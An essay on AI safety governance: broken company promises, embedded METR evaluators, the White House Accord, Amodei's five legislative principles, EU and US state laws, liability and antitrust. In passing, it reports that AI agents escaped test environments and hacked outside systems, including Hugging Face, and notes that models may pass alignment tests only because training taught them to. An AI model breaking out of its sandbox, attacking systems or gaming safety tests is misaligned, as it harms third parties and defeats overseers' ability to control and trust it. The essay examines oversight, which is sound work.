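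OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers to other teams, where it said the work would continue. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had never published how much computing power it had, so outsiders could not have checked whether it delivered the 20%.

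Google's best-known lapse was smaller. The company had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its important models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document, which followed about three weeks later. The delay was short, but hundreds of millions of people can try a model in that time. Google said the model was still experimental, though a company can give any model that label. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its word, and the company replied that it was keeping its commitments.

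Anthropic has also accepted some delays. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement.

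The waiting period is a modest sacrifice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5, so 14 days would lengthen such a cycle by 9% at most, and people and older models can keep working in the meantime. The postponed training is more impressive, because two months was roughly Fable 5.2's lead when it came out, judging by the pace of progress in the second half of 2026. Better protection against theft also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since a thief could sell the weights.

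### Disclosing incidents

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion the day after it traced the attack to its own agents, and it let outside investigators read the agents' messages. It deserves credit for this, although staying quiet would have been risky because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. Anthropic was under less pressure when it searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and published the break-ins it found. It could have waited until someone asked, although OpenAI's disclosure had made awkward questions likely.

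OpenAI's conduct before the intrusion looks worse. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In its own July account, OpenAI said that staff saw signs of trouble but did not understand them. Both can be true of different people at different times, but failing to understand a warning is easier to forgive than overruling one. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

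### Whether anyone can overrule the founders

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom held shares they would soon be able to sell, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

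Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to these events in their investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They described memos that Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and a director, had sent to other board members. In one, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

OpenAI relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Altman has blamed some of the trouble on his habit of avoiding conflict.

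Outsiders can't settle whether Altman deceived the board. Either way, the directors could not uphold their decision to fire him when the staff and the largest investor opposed it. A board meant to put safety before profit is a weak protection if the people who would lose money can reverse its decisions.

Anthropic gave a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, the power to choose most of its directors. Nobody has publicly tested that power with a decision with as much at stake as dismissing Altman. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half of the shareholders' votes. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes an interview in which Amodei said he was uneasy that so much power had come to a few people "almost overnight, almost by accident".

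The record is therefore mixed, both within each company and across companies. It gives outsiders some reason to believe what the companies disclose, but much less reason to believe they will keep their promises under serious competition.

### Examiners inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to help verify that the companies keep their promises. The evaluators would check that each company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and of the process that trains them. He cites the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

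Karpf objects that those supervisors are backed by the state and its power to fine. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that evaluators without those skills would be outmatched. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

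The body Amodei named was METR, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Some of its funding traces back to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

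METR would accept some of this. It said in an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight. It now publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflict it cannot remove.

The comparison of staff numbers is weaker than it looks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually stations about two resident inspectors at a plant with several hundred workers. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, six evaluators would be one for every 500, which is not a wildly different ratio. Unlike METR, the nuclear inspectors have a large agency behind them and detailed standards to check against, which is why so few of them can manage.

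### What the evaluators have done so far

Six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices by mid-October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and that it requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still insist on removing some sensitive findings.

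Three METR assessments from the autumn show how much the terms of outside review can vary. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement made before the evaluators moved in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had by far the best access.

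| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
| Speed of research, November | Eleven weeks of access, about fifteen interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

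So the evaluators learned more in November, but the public could check less of it. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove confidential material that might help its rivals move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing a way to speed up research would make the race worse, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything embarrassing about its research. Outsiders know about the removal because METR had the right to disclose it and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material.

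The evaluators have been willing to criticise. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research and wrote that it did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had drawn a lot from a small survey with vague questions. In November METR reviewed the next edition and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

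One discrepancy would probably never have become public without them. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

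This is decent evidence against the simplest version of Karpf's prediction, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have published none of it. But none of these findings stopped Anthropic from launching a product, so they don't show what METR would do if its conclusion put billions of dollars at risk, or how Anthropic would respond. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with four companies, which gave participants a "silent exit option". METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations shaped that pilot.

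A state mandate would fix some of these weaknesses, because the company could not throw the evaluators out and they would not need to stay on good terms with it to keep their access. But a mandate alone would not be enough. The law required Enron to have an auditor, but Enron chose and paid the auditor, and also bought consulting from the same firm. Government supervisors with the power to force changes can fail too. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

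A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. By contrast, nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack for METR, wrote in a personal capacity. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" while companies make few claims precise enough to verify. On this view, the redactions do more harm than they would in banking, because other researchers need the evidence to develop the standards.

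### A voluntary accord and five principles

President Trump chose to have the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by boards among the commitments. Trump called the document "morally binding".

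A company that breaks the Accord faces no stated penalty but may still face some legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has often treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. A vague promise is harder to enforce this way, and the commission would have to choose to act. Basu reports that David Sacks treated the Accord as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

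Two months later Amodei proposed what should come next. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton describes in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use.
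3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could work on its successors.
5. Rules would moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the whole industry.

The plan goes further than Amodei's proposal in June, which would have let the government stop a company from deploying a model but not from training one. It also addresses part of Karpf's criticism, which was about the September essay. Amodei now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger everybody.

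Amodei has also changed his position on the role of the states. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have let a federal law override state laws on the specific safety functions it covered. In November, he wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees and would accept only the narrowest federal override. A company seeking easy rules would normally prefer one weak national law to fifty stricter state laws, so this part of the plan is hard to explain as self-interest.

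Karpf could still reply that Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require, so the burden would fall mainly on its rivals. The choice of tester also matters, because if each company could pick its own licensed tester, a lenient one would get more business. In discussing another proposed US framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the government could test the models itself. With only about five frontier companies, that might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. The institute also warns that a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed the framework's deadline, so an underfunded agency would in effect approve everything.

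Congress may take up some of these questions in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto any new regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate.

### Laws that already single out these companies

The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". They must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can put other models in the same class. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their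 sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

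| Law | Test of the model | Test of the company | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

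The penalties differ greatly for a large company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Three per cent of that is about $2 billion, while $1 million is less than eight minutes' revenue. The American laws therefore depend mostly on publicity and on companies wanting to be seen obeying them.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The investigations would concern the agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act may not apply to these cases, because it exempts some research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers tests of this kind, The Next Web reported in October.

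The duty to report is also uncertain. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. On a narrow reading, breaking into Hugging Face and taking a limited amount of data might not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for a broader reading based on the law's purpose, partly because the definition was written for finished AI systems and fits models badly.

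### Regulating the model or the company

A developer can calculate in advance whether its model will exceed a threshold based on the number of operations used in training. But that number is a poor measure of danger. Developers can make a model much more capable after its main training, or distil a strong model into one that took far less computing power to train. A threshold that covered only frontier models in 2024 may also cover ordinary ones a few years later.

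Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, for example more than $1 billion a year. Many of the risks come from how a company works, including its security, its internal use of models and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. A rule about the company can cover these things before any product exists, including those that a rule about one model can miss. It would also exempt a university or small firm that trained a single large model.

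The July intrusion is a good argument for their approach, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered that one before the intrusion.

But spending is no better a guide than computing power to which models are dangerous. A company could spend billions on video generators, and a cheap copy of a frontier model could help a criminal as much as the original. Rules aimed at companies also do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights. It therefore makes sense that California uses a technical test to identify frontier developers and a revenue test to decide how much they must do.

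### Banks and nuclear plants

The law already puts special duties on some companies because their failure could harm other people. In 2008 the collapse of one large bank helped bring down others, and taxpayers paid to rescue many of the rest. The largest international banks must now hold extra capital, equal to between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, and plan for their own collapse. These rules apply to the company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would like AI rules to do the same.

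Part of the reason for giving banks special duties also applies to AI developers, since a flaw in a widely used model can harm thousands of businesses at once, and the developer won't pay for all the damage. But banks get deposit insurance and emergency loans from the state in return for their duties, and AI developers have no such bargain with the public. Rules that keep a company solvent also wouldn't address the danger from AI, since a developer could cause a disaster while making large profits, or go bankrupt without causing one.

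Nuclear operators are a closer comparison for catastrophic harm. An operator needs a licence for each plant before it starts up, because an accident could injure people far away who never agreed to the risk. This requirement is justified even if an accident is unlikely, as long as one would be terrible and careful engineering makes it much rarer. If the danger claim is true of current models, the same reasoning supports requiring companies to get permission before training or using them.

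The comparison between language models and nuclear reactors fails in two practical respects. Engineers know how reactors fail and can calculate how much protection each safety system adds, but nobody can yet do this for a language model. A reactor also stays where it is, so closing it removes the danger. But if a government refuses one AI company permission, a rival abroad may go ahead instead.

In June Amodei thought cars, aircraft and drugs were better analogies for now, though he accepted that powerful AI might later, "perhaps relatively soon", resemble nuclear materials. He would have regulators test a model as they test a new aircraft. That comparison fits the evidence on hacking fairly well, since testers can measure how many working exploits a model builds. It fits loss of control less well, because there is no agreed test for it.

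### Lawsuits after the harm

Someone who doubts that regulators can write good rules in time might prefer to let victims sue. Courts usually ask whether a company took reasonable care, and the risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to find dangers regulators haven't thought of. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside new regulation, and says obeying the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees liability is vital but doubts that it gives companies strong enough incentives by itself.

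Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm greater than its own worth, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so it would be worth spending $5 billion to remove the risk. But if the company is worth $1.4 trillion, its owners' expected loss in court is at most $1.4 billion, and they would do better to save the $5 billion. Liability gives them only 14% of the incentive they should have. This problem doesn't arise for ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because the company can pay for the damage in full.

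American law deals with this for nuclear power by making operators share the cost. Each has to buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they would all contribute to a common fund of about $16 billion. AI developers could do something similar, which would give each a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. But $16 billion is a tiny fraction of the damage in the example, and a victim would also have to show whose model caused the harm.

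### When cooperation looks like collusion

For critics who worry mainly about the companies' power, competition law is a natural remedy. It lets authorities block takeovers or stop a developer from using its control of one market to capture another. Competition is more doubtful as a safety measure. More rivals may give customers a choice of safer products, but closer competition leaves each developer less time for testing.

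The same body of law can also hinder efforts to slow AI development. US law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement to develop AI more slowly closely resembles such a restriction, whatever the reason for it. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

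The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Several executives can legally favour a slower pace, and each can legally slow down because it seems wise. Public statements alone are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, though a court might see them as invitations to make one. A joint promise with dates and limits would make a slowdown verifiable, but it would also give the subscribers much stronger evidence.

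Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing to the US Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and said such arguments should be made to Congress.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, since sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay a product. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, presumably because they feared companies would use it to hide ordinary collusion, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what is allowed.

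A law that set the pace would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying a public rule rather than a private agreement. US courts also generally protect companies' right to lobby together for such a law. This gives Amodei's fifth principle an advantage over any voluntary pact, including the Accord, but Congress would have to decide what pace to allow.
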